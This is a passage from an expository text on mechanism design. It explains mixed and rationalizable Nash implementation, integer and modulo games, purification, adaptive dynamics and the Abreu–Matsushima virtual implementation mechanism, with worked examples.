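| **Bottom** | z | x | w |

State 1 has two pure equilibria, Middle with Centre and Bottom with Right, and both give w. In state 2 the participants disagree about w and x. Participant 1 wants to match participant 2's choice and participant 2 wants to avoid a match, so no cell with w or x is an equilibrium. The only pure equilibrium is Top with Left, which gives y, the outcome the designer wants.

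But suppose that in state 2 participant 1 tosses a coin between Middle and Bottom, and participant 2 tosses one between Centre and Right. Each gets w half the time and x half the time, and neither can gain by changing. Both prefer this to y, which is as bad for them as any available outcome. Top can give participant 1 only y or z, so Middle dominates it in state 2, and Centre dominates Left for participant 2 in the same way. The designer is relying on both participants to send dominated messages and accept their worst outcome, because their conflict over two better outcomes, w and x, has no pure equilibrium. Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos (2022) call this logic "extremely dubious" in *Compellingness in Nash Implementation*.

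A better-designed finite table would not help, because Jackson's argument covers every finite mechanism that implements the goal in pure equilibria. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) summarises the argument.

1. Delete every message that can never lead to w or x, whatever the other participant sends. Some messages remain for each participant, because the mechanism must have an equilibrium that gives w in state 1.
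2. The smaller mechanism is finite, so it has an equilibrium in state 2, possibly a mixed one.
3. That equilibrium gives w or x with positive probability. If it gave only y and z, participant 2 could pick a message that participant 1 sometimes sends, reply to it in a way that gives w or x, and do better.
4. Now restore the deleted messages. They lead only to y or z, which both participants like least in state 2, so nobody wants to switch to one. The equilibrium of the smaller mechanism is also an equilibrium of the full one.
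5. Its outcome is sometimes wrong. Since the full mechanism has no bad pure equilibrium, this one must be mixed.

The argument needs finiteness only in its second step, and an integer game can avoid its conclusion. In one such game, each participant either stays out or enters, and anyone who enters asks for w or x and names a whole number. If both stay out, the outcome is y. If only one enters, the outcome is z. If both enter, whoever named the higher number gets the outcome they asked for, with ties going to participant 1.

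In state 1, participant 2 does better by entering, whatever participant 1 does, so participant 1 enters too, and both ask for w. In state 2, if there is any chance that one will enter, the other wants to enter with a high number. Both would then be in a contest without an equilibrium, so the only equilibrium is for both to stay out, and the outcome is y. The integer game therefore implements a goal that no finite mechanism can implement once mixed equilibria count. But the equilibrium in state 2 is a poor prediction of what people would do, since either participant could enter without risk, and both would be better off if they did.

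Jackson's example does not allow payments or restrict preferences in a way that would make payments useful. Chen and colleagues proved that with both lotteries and payments, any monotonic social choice function can be implemented by a finite mechanism, even when mixed equilibria are taken into account.

### Right outcomes that arise by chance

Mixed equilibria can also help a designer who accepts several outcomes in the same state. Even when Maskin takes mixed equilibria into account, he requires every right outcome to result from a pure equilibrium. Mezzetti and Renou (2010), in *Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, drop that requirement. They ask that every right outcome occur with positive probability in some equilibrium, pure or mixed, and that no equilibrium ever give a wrong one. This must hold for any payoffs that fit the participants' rankings.

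Their example has two participants and four outcomes, which could be the possible sites for a shared building. The rankings, from best to worst, are:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | East, North, South, West | North, West, South, East |
| Participant 2 | South, North, East, West | South, West, North, East |

The designer accepts only North in state 1 but any of the four sites in state 2. This rule cannot be implemented under Maskin's definition because it is not monotonic. Both participants rank East last in state 2, so East cannot fall in either ranking when the state changes to 1. A monotonic rule that accepts East in state 2 would therefore have to accept it in state 1 too.

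Mezzetti and Renou's mechanism is a small table:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | North | East |
| **Bottom** | West | South |

In state 1, participant 1 prefers North to West and East to South, so always picks Top. Participant 2 then picks Left, and the outcome is North. In state 2 there are two pure equilibria: Top with Left, which gives North, and Bottom with Right, which gives South. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which all four sites are possible. If the participants value their first, second, third and fourth choices at 3, 2, 1 and 0, each participant picks either option with probability one half, and each site is chosen with probability one quarter.

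Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary fails for this mixed equilibrium because the participants compare lotteries. East rises when the state changes from 2 to 1, but West falls from second place to last, which is enough to break the indifference between the two messages.

*Set-monotonicity* replaces Maskin monotonicity, which applies to each right outcome separately. Set-monotonicity requires all the right outcomes to stay right, but only if none of them falls in anybody's ranking. An outcome counts as falling here even if it was strictly better than another and is now only equally good. In the version published in 2012, Mezzetti and Renou proved that set-monotonicity is necessary for their kind of implementation, and that it is sufficient when there are at least three participants and no veto power holds.

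This brings in some important rules, including the Pareto correspondence, which permits every efficient outcome. That rule violates Maskin monotonicity. Suppose that one person prefers x to y, another prefers y to x, and everyone else is indifferent. Both outcomes are efficient. If the first person becomes indifferent too, y is better for one person and worse for nobody, so the rule no longer permits x. Maskin monotonicity would require it to keep x, because nobody has come to prefer another outcome to x. Set-monotonicity lets the designer drop x because the first person no longer strictly prefers it to y.

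Mezzetti and Renou also cover the strong core, a version of the same idea in which groups can object to an outcome. They cover the top cycle as well. When voters have strict rankings, the top cycle is the smallest set of candidates who each beat every candidate outside the set in a majority vote.

This requires the designer to leave some of the choice to chance, which is acceptable only if the designer is content with every outcome on the list. The general proof uses an infinite mechanism with an integer game, although Mezzetti and Renou give conditions under which a finite one is enough in some economic settings. For a social choice function, Xiong's theorem implies that dropping the pure-equilibrium requirement gains nothing once lotteries are available.

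*Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) combines this approach with a safety requirement that the outcome must still be acceptable if up to a given number of participants depart from equilibrium. An ordinary integer game does not guarantee this, because its winner can choose any outcome.

### Do people really toss coins?

A designer might hope to ignore mixed equilibria on the grounds that people don't leave important decisions to chance. This argument has some merit, because each participant in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between several messages, and it isn't obvious why they would choose among them with exactly the probabilities the equilibrium requires.

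John Harsanyi answered this objection in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player knows. Almost every mixed equilibrium then closely resembles a pure equilibrium of the game with this small private uncertainty. Economists call this the *purification* argument.

In state 2 of the site example, suppose participant 1 values North at slightly more or slightly less than 3, with equal probability, and participant 2's value for South varies in the same way. Each knows only their own value. If participant 1 expects Left and Right to be equally likely, Top and Bottom are equally good when North is worth exactly 3, so participant 1 strictly prefers Top when it is worth slightly more and Bottom when it is worth slightly less. Similarly, participant 2 chooses Right if South is worth slightly more than 3 and Left if it is worth slightly less. Neither participant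 randomises, but each sees the other's two actions as equally likely because they don't know the other's value. This remains true however small the variation is.

In the modulo game, all three numbers give a participant the same chance of winning, so small changes in how much participants value the outcomes wouldn't determine which number they choose, but a slight private liking for one number would. If each number is equally likely to be a participant's favourite, the others face the same odds as if that participant had chosen at random, with equal probability for each number.

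Mezzetti and Renou stress that complete information is an idealisation. Participants in any real mechanism would have small doubts about each other's preferences, and under these conditions a mixed equilibrium can reappear as a pure one, an effect known as purification. Chen and colleagues conclude that ignoring mixed equilibria would be particularly problematic for a designer who wants a mechanism to withstand small doubts about the state.

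Mixed equilibria deserve to be taken seriously for two further reasons. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that a mixed strategy can describe what the other players believe about someone who in fact makes a definite choice. Mezzetti and Renou also cite experiments, surveyed by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which mixed equilibria predicted behaviour well in some kinds of game, including coordination games. The sites game in state 2 is a coordination game. A designer therefore needs a reason to expect the truthful equilibrium, although these results don't imply that people will play the mixed one when a truthful one is available.

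### Equilibria that everyone would rather avoid

One possible reason to ignore mixed equilibria is that everyone prefers the truthful equilibrium. Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos build on this idea in a 2022 draft, which proposes a compromise where the designer may ignore a mixed equilibrium unless it is *compelling*, meaning at least as good for everyone as every pure equilibrium and better for someone. The coin tosses in Jackson's example are compelling, since both participants prefer them to y. The draft also gives an example with three participants, each of whom is indispensable in at least one state, so the problem isn't limited to two participants.

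It does seem to depend on the designer wanting something perverse, namely an outcome that both people rank last. Chatterji and colleagues change one detail of the example to test this: in state 2, both participants now strictly prefer y to z. Each participant announces a whole number from 0 to k, and the outcome is:

- y if both announce k;
- w if both announce the same number below k;
- x if participant 2's number is the next one after participant 1's, with 0 following k − 1;
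- z in every other case.

When k is 2, this is Jackson's mechanism. For larger k, the mechanism still has the right pure equilibria, but randomising becomes less attractive. Suppose that in state 2 participant 1 values w, x, y and z at 10, 8, 3 and 0, and participant 2 values them at 8, 10, 3 and 0. If both pick at random from the k numbers below k, they get w with probability 1/k, x with probability 1/k, and z the rest of the time. Each has an expected payoff of 18/k. When k is 2, that is 9, three times what y gives them. When k is 10, it is only 1.8, so both would rather have y.

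To choose k, the designer needs to know a lower limit on how much participants care about the difference between any two outcomes, but doesn't need to know their exact payoffs. The smaller that limit is, the more messages the mechanism needs.

In the version published in 2026, Chatterji and colleagues set a stricter standard. A mechanism passes only if it has a pure equilibrium that every participant strictly prefers to any mixed equilibrium with an undesired outcome. Under the 2022 definition, the designer could ignore the draw in the modulo game, which is not compelling because participant 2 prefers the truth. The draw disqualifies the mechanism under the published definition, because participants 1 and 3 prefer the draw. The stricter standard is more sensible here, since two of the three participants would not want to leave the bad equilibrium.

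Chatterji and colleagues give conditions under which a finite mechanism meets this standard without payments or integer games, and they identify a class of voting problems that satisfies those conditions. According to their survey of earlier work, economists had dealt with mixed equilibria under complete information only by using infinite mechanisms, a different prediction of behaviour, payments or something similar, or exact information about how participants value lotteries.

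The compromise still assumes that people can avoid an equilibrium they all dislike, and Aumann's example of the risky 9 and the cautious 7 suggests that they may not. If they fail, the result is worse than in Jackson's mechanism. With k equal to 10, two participants who randomise get z eight times in ten, although the designer never wants z and both participants rank it last. The published paper includes an argument, described there as preliminary, that its mechanism would steer people away from such equilibria. The argument is based on which equilibria are stable.

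## Do integer games work if participants are rational but not in equilibrium?

Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, assumes that participants predict each other's behaviour correctly, which is hard to defend when people are using a mechanism for the first time. *Rationalizability*, which Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed independently in 1984, drops this assumption. It still assumes that participants are rational and that this is common knowledge, but they may be wrong about each other's messages.

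The rationalizable messages are those left after repeatedly removing every message that is not a best reply to any belief about what the others will send, until there is nothing left to remove. After each round, only beliefs about the remaining messages count, because nobody will expect the removed ones. A mechanism achieves *rationalizable implementation* of a social choice function if, in every state, each participant has at least one rationalizable message and every combination of rationalizable messages gives the right outcome.

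This test is demanding because the combinations include those in which participants act on contradictory beliefs. A mechanism that passes it also has no bad equilibria, pure or mixed, because every message that participants send in an equilibrium is rationalizable.

*Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions* (Xiong, 2023) gives two reasons to prefer this test. It is clearer what participants must know for the prediction to hold, and designers who want a mechanism to withstand small doubts usually need rationalizable implementation anyway. *On Interim Rationalizable Monotonicity* (Jain and Lombardi, 2022) proves a version of the second point for participants with private information. Suppose a designer requires only that one good equilibrium exist, in which everybody would strictly lose by deviating, and that its outcomes stay close to the right ones when participants' beliefs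 differ slightly from those the designer assumed. Even this is possible only for goals that some mechanism can rationalizably implement.

### Why naming the highest number is not enough

The canonical mechanism fails the test in the three-person example. Suppose the true state is t, where b is right. The false report (s, a, 0) is rationalizable for all three participants:

- Participants 2 and 3 may each expect the other two to send (s, a, 0). Each would then get 2 from a and could get nothing better by dissenting, so joining the lie is a best reply.
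- Participant 1 may expect the other two to tell the truth. The designer would then refuse participant 1's request for a, and the outcome would be b, the best outcome participant 1 could get against honest reports. Lying is therefore a best reply here too.

If all three act on these beliefs, they all report s and the outcome is a. Participant 1 could have challenged the lie by asking for c, but didn't expect a lie.

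The contest over numbers does not eliminate any messages either. If participant 1 expects the others to lie, asking for c is a best reply with any number, because the number doesn't matter when only one participant dissents. Participant 2 may then expect participant 1 to ask for c with the number 4 and participant 3 to send (s, a, 0). Asking for b with the number 5 is a best reply to this because it wins the contest. Participant 3 can justify asking for e with the number 5 in the same way. Any other positive number is a best reply if the participant expects the rival to name a lower one, so all these messages survive and the outcome may be b, c or e.

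Kunimoto, Saran and Serrano (2025) note in *Rationalizable Incentives* that a participant in an integer game or a modulo game has a best reply to any specific messages from the others. Under rationalizability, a message survives if it is a best reply to at least one belief that the elimination has not ruled out.

### A prize that is never certain

Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux solved this problem in 2011 by making the prize uncertain. In their mechanism, as Xiong describes it, whoever names the highest number still wins, but gets their chosen outcome only with probability (n − 1)/n, where n is a whole number they also choose. Otherwise the outcome is a fallback that is nobody's favourite in any state. A lone dissenter faces a similar lottery between an outcome on their menu and a bad one.

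Kunimoto and Serrano, in *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences*, use a version in which nobody wins the contest. When participants disagree widely, each has an equal share of the chance to decide the outcome, and naming a higher number makes a participant's own share less likely to go to the fallback. A participant who names z gets their request with probability z/(z + 1) within that share. Suppose the request is worth 10 and the fallback 0. Leaving the other participants' shares aside, the expected payoffs are:

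| Number named | Chance of the request | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 6.67 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 9 |
| 99 | 99/100 | 9.9 |

The payoff rises with the number a participant names but never reaches 10. Naming 6 is strictly better than naming 5 whatever the rivals name, and 7 is better still, so no number is a best reply to any belief. In an ordinary integer game, by contrast, 5 is as good as 6 against a rival who names 4.

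In Kunimoto and Serrano's mechanism, a consensus requires everyone to name the number 1. Anyone who names a higher number is therefore certain to face one of the lotteries, where naming the next higher number would have been better. This rules out every message with a number above 1.

It also rules out messages with the number 1 for anyone who doubts that the others will agree. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the others will agree on an outcome worth 8, and a 10 per cent chance that they won't. Naming 1 gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7. But the participant could name 99 and ask for the consensus outcome if the others agree and the outcome worth 10 if they don't. This gives 0.99 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10), or about 8.1. Naming 1 is therefore not a best reply, and neither is naming 99, because 100 is better.

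The only messages left come from participants who are certain that everyone will report the same state. In the three-person example, when t is true, participant 1 would report s only if certain that the others will too. Participant 1 would then get 3 from a, but if the fallback is e, could get 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 by asking for c with the number 9. So participant 1 never reports s. Participants 2 and 3 then can't be certain of a consensus on s, which removes their false reports too and leaves only truthful ones.

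The objection about missing best replies applies even more strongly to this device than to the ordinary integer game because, as Kunimoto and colleagues point out, the device lacks a best reply even against definite messages from the others. The proof concludes that nobody expects disagreement, because anyone who did would have no best message to send. But a real participant might name 99 and be content with 9.9. If participants settle for messages that are almost best, the proof no longer rules out disagreement.

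### What the designer's goal must satisfy

The condition that removes a false consensus is *strict Maskin monotonicity*. If x is right in θ and wrong in θ′, there must be a participant i and an outcome y, possibly a lottery, such that

u_i(x, θ) > u_i(y, θ) and u_i(y, θ′) > u_i(x, θ′).

Maskin's own condition allows the whistle-blower to be indifferent between x and y in θ. The condition for rationalizable implementation does not, because if the whistle-blower could get a different outcome that was just as good as x, the message producing it would also be a best reply, so it would survive the elimination and give a wrong outcome. Xiong notes that the two conditions coincide when preferences are strict.

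Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux proved that a social choice function can be implemented in rationalizable strategies only if it satisfies strict Maskin monotonicity. They also proved that this condition is sufficient if there are at least three participants and the function satisfies two further assumptions.

One condition is *no worst alternative*, which requires that the right outcome never be any participant's worst outcome. The designer can then always find a fallback that is worse for a dissenter. If the right outcome were a participant's worst, no message could make things worse for them, so every message would be a best reply and their reports would contain no information.

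Xiong shows that a designer can do without the no-worst-alternative assumption by ignoring participants for whom the right outcome is the worst one. In an example with four participants, these are participant 4 in state 1, participant 3 in state 2 and participant 2 in state 3. The designer accepts state 1 if participants 1, 2 and 3 report it, state 2 if participants 1, 2 and 4 do, and state 3 if participants 1, 3 and 4 do. This requires a stronger form of monotonicity. A participant can challenge a false report only if the designer would listen to them in every state that elimination has not yet ruled out, so the order in which false reports disappear matters. Under the no-worst-alternative assumption, the order is irrelevant. Xiong uses this to explain why the condition looks so much like Maskin's even though the theory of behaviour is so different.

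The other assumption is *responsiveness*, meaning that different states have different right outcomes. Suppose instead that b were right in two states, t and t′. In equilibrium, a consensus on t′ when t is true would be harmless, because the outcome would still be b. But if both reports are rationalizable, some participants may report t and others t′, and the disagreement can lead to the fallback.

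The remedy is to group such states and treat reports of any states in the same group as agreement. A whistle-blower must then be able to challenge all the reports in a false group. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux have the whistle-blower name one outcome that works against all of them. Xiong lets the whistle-blower list an outcome for each state in the group, and another participant's report determines which outcome applies.

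This change gives an exact answer when there are at least three participants and no worst alternative. Xiong proves that a social choice function can then be rationalizably implemented if and only if the states can be divided into groups, each with a single right outcome, that meet the following condition. For any group with right outcome x and any state θ′ outside it, there is a participant i such that, for every state θ in the group, some y satisfies the two inequalities above. The participant must be the same for every θ in the group, but y may vary with θ.

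The condition can be hard to check, because even ten states can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. *Two-Player Rationalizable Implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2023) gives a procedure for constructing the groups.

Jain and colleagues also show that the two-participant case is harder under rationalizability than under Nash equilibrium. Suppose participant 1 reports θ and participant 2 reports θ′. Under Nash equilibrium, the designer can choose an outcome that leaves a deviating participant no better off. Under rationalizability, the outcome must either be the right one or make the deviating participant strictly worse off. Sometimes the only outcome that meets this requirement creates a bad equilibrium in a third state. Jain and colleagues construct a goal that satisfies all of Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux's conditions except the number of participants. A designer can implement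 this goal in Nash equilibrium, but no mechanism can rationalizably implement it.

The reverse can't happen. Under complete information, as Jain and Lombardi note, any social choice function that is rationalizably implementable is also Nash implementable.

### When several outcomes are right

Dropping the assumption of correct beliefs can help a designer who accepts several outcomes. Kunimoto and Serrano give an example with two participants, which we can present as a choice of day for a meeting. The rankings, from best to worst, are:

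| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Thursday, Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday | Thursday, Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday |
| Participant 2 | Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday | Thursday, Wednesday, Monday, Tuesday |

The designer accepts any day in state 1 but only Thursday in state 2. This violates Maskin monotonicity, because Monday has not fallen in anyone's ranking and so would have to stay right. Yet a finite mechanism works. Participant 1 picks a row and participant 2 a column:

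| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Monday | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| **2** | Tuesday | Monday | Monday | Wednesday |
| **3** | Monday | Tuesday | Monday | Wednesday |
| **4** | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday | Thursday |

In state 1, every row and every column is a best reply to some choice by the other participant, so all four days can occur. Participant 1 might pick row 1 in the hope of Monday while participant 2 picks column C in the hope of Tuesday. One of them is wrong about the other, but the designer is happy with either day. In state 2, column D is better for participant 2 than every other column, whatever participant 1 does. Participant 1 works this out and picks row 4, so the meeting is on Thursday.

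Rules of this kind must satisfy *uniform monotonicity*: if none of the right outcomes in θ falls in anybody's ranking when the state changes to θ′, all of them must still be right. Like Mezzetti and Renou's set-monotonicity, it applies to the right outcomes as a group. In the example, Tuesday falls in participant 2's ranking, so the designer may drop Monday and Wednesday too. For a social choice function, uniform monotonicity is the same as Maskin monotonicity.

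Kunimoto and Serrano prove that uniform monotonicity is necessary. It is also sufficient if there are at least three participants, versions of no worst alternative and responsiveness hold, and a further condition prevents participants from all having the same favourite among another state's right outcomes. Their general mechanism uses the probabilistic device to force a consensus on the state. A modulo game then picks a "king", who chooses one of the right outcomes. Each participant can expect the king to be someone else who will choose that participant's favourite. At most one of them will be right about who is king, but any outcome the king can choose is acceptable.

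More recently, Kunimoto and colleagues have extended the approach to private information while requiring that best replies exist. Ordinarily, honesty must be a best reply to honesty for each selection of outcomes the designer wants to implement. They prove that rationalizable implementation requires only that each participant have some acceptable selection under which honesty is at least as good as any lie under the other selections. This weaker condition leaves room for efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, and their mechanisms achieve it, at least approximately, in settings where equilibrium implementation fails. However, they do not give an exact characterisation, because their mechanisms need stronger conditions than the one they prove necessary.

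*Börgers's Open Question Resolved* finds that repeated elimination also helps when participants merely avoid dominated messages. In that case, a finite mechanism with lotteries can implement some non-dictatorial functions when there are three or more outcomes.

### Participants who adjust over time

People might also reach an equilibrium by trial and error, without reasoning about each other. Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information* (published in a journal in 1999), studies whether they would do so under the canonical mechanism. In the model, participants use the mechanism repeatedly, and occasionally one reconsiders and may switch to any message that would do at least as well against the others' current messages.

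Truthful reporting is not stable under these dynamics in the original mechanism, because a participant can make a request that the designer refuses and be no worse off. Such requests are harmless in equilibrium, but here they can give someone else a reason to stop reporting truthfully. In state t of the three-person example, suppose everyone reports the truth and the outcome is b. If participant 1 asks for c, the designer refuses and the outcome is still b. But participant 3 can now ask for e with the number 1, win the integer game and get 6 instead of 2.

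Cabrales therefore punishes lone dissenters unless they make the specific request that exposes a lie. The punishment must leave everyone else at least as well off, which is possible if the designer can fine the dissenter and share out the money. Two further conditions are strict Maskin monotonicity and a requirement that nobody like another participant's favourite outcome better than a right one. The participants then reach a right outcome with probability one and stay there. A typical path from a lie to the truth has four steps:

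1. The whistle-blower gains by challenging the false consensus.
2. Somebody else gains by dissenting too and naming a higher number. The winner gets the favourite outcome for the preferences they report, so it pays to report them truthfully.
3. Other participants switch to the true state and a right outcome, with numbers high enough to win.
4. When only one dissenter is left, the designer punishes them, and they gain by joining the others.

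The numbers make disagreement unstable, so participants keep changing their messages until they agree on the truth. Cabrales shows that a punishment can have the same effect. In a second mechanism, any disagreement other than a valid challenge leads to an outcome P that everyone likes less than every right outcome. This mechanism has many bad Nash equilibria, because when several people disagree, nobody can change the outcome from P alone. But for the same reason, nobody loses by changing their message, so participants can drift towards the truth until only one person disagrees with the rest. That person then gains by joining them. This requires some extra conditions on preferences, including that the participants exposed by a successful challenge like its outcome no more than P.

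Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, ask which goals any mechanism can reach in this way. They find that *quasimonotonicity* is necessary. It requires a right outcome to stay right when preferences change, as long as every outcome that was strictly worse for a participant is still strictly worse for that participant. Quasimonotonicity is also sufficient when there are at least three participants and no worst alternative.

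Neither quasimonotonicity nor Maskin monotonicity implies the other. The Pareto correspondence violates Maskin monotonicity because it can drop an outcome x when the one person who preferred x to y becomes indifferent. Quasimonotonicity allows this, because y is no longer strictly worse than x for that person. The Pareto correspondence satisfies quasimonotonicity as long as no two outcomes leave everybody indifferent between them. The equilibria that matter for these dynamics are strict, meaning that anyone who alone changed their message would be worse off. Cabrales and Serrano show that the same two conditions guarantee implementation in strict Nash equilibrium, without the no-veto-power condition.

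Their mechanism uses a finite modulo game, which they say is not essential and could be replaced by an outcome that is bad for everyone. Under rationalizability, a modulo game would not remove disagreement, since each number is a best reply to some belief. In their mechanism, the game only has to ensure that participants lose nothing by reporting the truth.

The convergence results don't limit how long convergence takes, and they depend on participants sometimes switching to messages that are no better than their current ones. In the mechanism with outcome P, participants who switched only for a definite gain could stay at P forever. Cabrales and Serrano suggest that if lying made participants even slightly worse off, they could move to telling the truth quite fast.

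## How do Abreu and Matsushima replace the integer with small fines?

In *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (1992), Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima present their mechanism as an alternative to integer games. They write that research on Nash implementation is "compromised by its reliance on game forms with unnatural features", and give integer games as their example. They also object to modulo games, which work only if the analyst ignores mixed strategies. Their mechanism has finitely many messages and no integer game. Each participant submits a long list of reports, and whoever first departs from a reference report pays a small fine. With three or more participants, this can achieve almost any social choice function, monotonic or not. The outcome is predicted by repeatedly removing strictly dominated messages, so participants need not be in equilibrium. However,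 the designer must accept a small chance of a wrong outcome.

### Almost the right outcome

*Virtual implementation* means producing the right outcome with probability as close to one as desired, but not exactly one. Formally, a rule F is virtually implementable if, for every ε > 0, some mechanism fully implements another rule whose lotteries are within ε of F's outcomes. Matsushima introduced the idea in 1988.

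This small concession removes the monotonicity obstacle. In the earlier election with seven voters, plurality rule violated monotonicity when two voters changed their ranking from r, q, p to q, r, p and the winner changed from p to q. Suppose the designer had aimed for a lottery that picks p with probability 98 per cent, and q and r with 1 per cent each, instead of p itself. The two voters would object to moving 1 per cent from r to q before the change in their ranking, but would welcome it afterwards. The lottery has therefore fallen in their ranking, so they can act as whistle-blowers.

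The same idea works in general. Sen and Abreu (1991), in *Virtual Implementation in Nash Equilibrium*, proved that with at least three participants every social choice rule is virtually implementable, under mild restrictions on preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof for rules that depend only on how people rank lotteries:

1. Replace each right outcome with a nearby lottery that gives every basic outcome some chance.
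2. Nobody has a favourite among such lotteries, because another one always gives their best outcome slightly more probability. The no-veto-power condition therefore never comes into play.
3. If the right lottery changes between two states, somebody must rank lotteries differently in the two states. Some small shift of probability is then bad for that person in the first state and good in the second, so the new rule is monotonic.
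4. Maskin's theorem now applies.

The last step brings back the canonical mechanism, including its contest, though Maskin and Sjostrom add that the original mechanisms of 1988 and 1991 behave better than this version. With two participants, some functions still cannot be implemented, but Sen and Abreu found a simple test to identify them. The 1992 paper then showed that the designer did not need Nash equilibrium either.

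### Getting people to tell the truth about themselves

The mechanism first needs one report from each participant that they have a strict reason to make truthfully. It asks them about their own preferences, and with a small probability that answer alone decides the outcome. The designer prepares a menu of lotteries in advance and picks the one that suits the preferences the participant reported. These are *dictator lotteries*. If y_i(θ_i) is the lottery that participant i gets by reporting preferences θ_i, the menu must satisfy

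u_i(y_i(θ_i), θ_i) > u_i(y_i(θ_i′), θ_i)

for every false report θ_i′. Chen and colleagues credit the proof that such menus exist to the 1992 paper.

In the three-person example with outcomes a to e, the menus don't need to involve chance. Participant 1 gets a if they report the ranking they have in state s, and c if they report the one they have in state t. In either state, telling the truth gives them a payoff of 6 and lying gives them 3. Participant 2 gets d or b in the same way, with the same payoffs. Participant 3 has the same ranking in both states, so the designer doesn't need to ask them for their own ranking.

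Lotteries become necessary when two possible preferences rank the outcomes in the same order. Suppose a participant values x at 10 and z at 0, and values y at 8, 4 or 2. All three possibilities give the ranking x, y, z. The designer can still tell them apart with two choices:

- y for certain, or a 30 per cent chance of x and otherwise z, which is worth 3;
- y for certain, or a 60 per cent chance of x and otherwise z, which is worth 6.

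The designer draws one of the two choices at random and makes it on the participant's behalf, according to the value of y they reported. Their average payoffs are:

| True value of y | Reports 8 | Reports 4 | Reports 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |

Telling the truth is strictly best in every row. When there are more possible preferences, the designer includes at least one choice on which each pair of preferences disagrees, then draws one choice at random. A liar gets the worse option in at least one of these choices and never gets a better option than the truth would give.

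The method can't distinguish between people who rank all lotteries in the same order. Somebody who values x, y and z at 20, 16 and 0 makes the same choices as somebody who values them at 10, 8 and 0, so we can't tell them apart with any menu. The method also doesn't work for a person who is indifferent among all the outcomes.

Dictator lotteries were designed for an earlier mechanism, and Banerjee and colleagues use them again in their 2025 mechanism, which also avoids integer and modulo games.

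### Cutting the decision into pieces

A truthful report about oneself isn't enough, because the designer can't let the dictator lotteries decide the outcome very often. These lotteries would frequently give the wrong outcome, such as c in state t. The designer uses them to get a reference for checking everything else.

Glazer and Perry (1996), in *Virtual Implementation in Backwards Induction*, present a version in which participants report in turn, and list how it differs from the original. The simultaneous version described here uses their quantities. All n participants simultaneously submit K + 1 reports each. Report 0 describes only the participant's own preferences, while reports 1 to K each describe everyone's preferences. The participants' 0th reports together form the *reference profile*. The designer then does three things.

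1. With probability ε/n for each participant, the designer uses that participant's dictator lottery.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − ε, is cut into K equal pieces. Report k decides piece k. If at least n − 1 participants name the same profile in report k, that piece goes to the right outcome for that profile. Otherwise it goes to some fixed outcome.
3. Whoever is first to name a profile that differs from the reference pays a fine F. If several participants do so in the same report, they all pay. Everybody also pays a much smaller fine f for each of their reports 1 to K that differs from the reference.

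Glazer and Perry note that the original mechanism has two kinds of punishment. The second, a small fine, gives people a strict reason to avoid a false report even when that report alone would change nothing, as is often the case with three or more participants.

Two inequalities hold the design together. Let ξ be the most that anybody could gain from a change in the whole outcome, and let Δ be the least that anybody would lose by choosing the wrong dictator lottery. Then

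ξ/K < F and F + Kf < εΔ/n.

The first inequality makes the fine larger than anything a participant could gain from one piece. The second makes the loss from a false report 0 larger than all the fines the participant could avoid by making it.

In the three-person example, payoffs range from 0 to 6, so ξ is at most 6. With K pieces, a lie in one piece gains at most 6/K, which is less than a fine of 0.1 once K exceeds 60. Let K be 100 and the smaller fine be 0.0001, so that a participant's fines total at most 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. Choosing the wrong dictator lottery lowers a participant's payoff by 3. If the lotteries for participants 1 and 2 each have a 4 per cent chance of being used, a false report 0 lowers the expected payoff by 0.04 × 3 = 0.12, which is more than 0.11.

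When everyone is truthful in state t, the pieces give b with probability 92 per cent. Participant 2's lottery adds 4 per cent for b, and participant 1's lottery gives c with the remaining 4 per cent. In state s, the outcome is a with probability 96 per cent and d with probability 4 per cent.

### Why only truthful reports survive

Suppose the true state is t. The proof removes messages in 101 rounds, starting with reports 0.

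In the first round of elimination, if participant 1 or 2 lies about their own preferences in report 0, correcting that report alone gains them 0.12 from the dictator lottery. The correction may add fines, but these total at most 0.11, and reports 0 do not affect the pieces. The corrected message is therefore strictly better whatever the others send, so every message with a false report 0 is eliminated.

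From now on everyone can count on a true reference. The second round removes messages in which report 1 is false. The argument compares each such message with one that corrects only report 1 and leaves any later lies in place. There are two cases, depending on whether both of the other participants tell the truth in report 1.

| The others' report 1 | Effect of the correction on piece 1 | Effect on the participant's fines |
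|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | None, since two matching reports decide it | Saves at least 0.0001 |
| At least one false | Loses less than 0.06 | Saves 0.1001 |

In the first case, the participant may still be the first to lie in a later report and owe the larger fine, but no longer owes the smaller fine for report 1. In the second case, somebody else is now the first to lie. Correcting report 1 makes the participant better off in both cases, so messages with a false report 1 are strictly dominated too.

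The same table then applies to report 2. In general, suppose the earlier rounds have removed every lie in reports 0 to k − 1. Anyone who lies in report k must then be the first to lie or tie for first. Correcting that report either lets them avoid the fine F, which is larger than any possible loss on piece k, or leaves piece k unchanged and saves them f. Lies in report k are therefore removed too. Once this process reaches report 100, only truthful reports remain.

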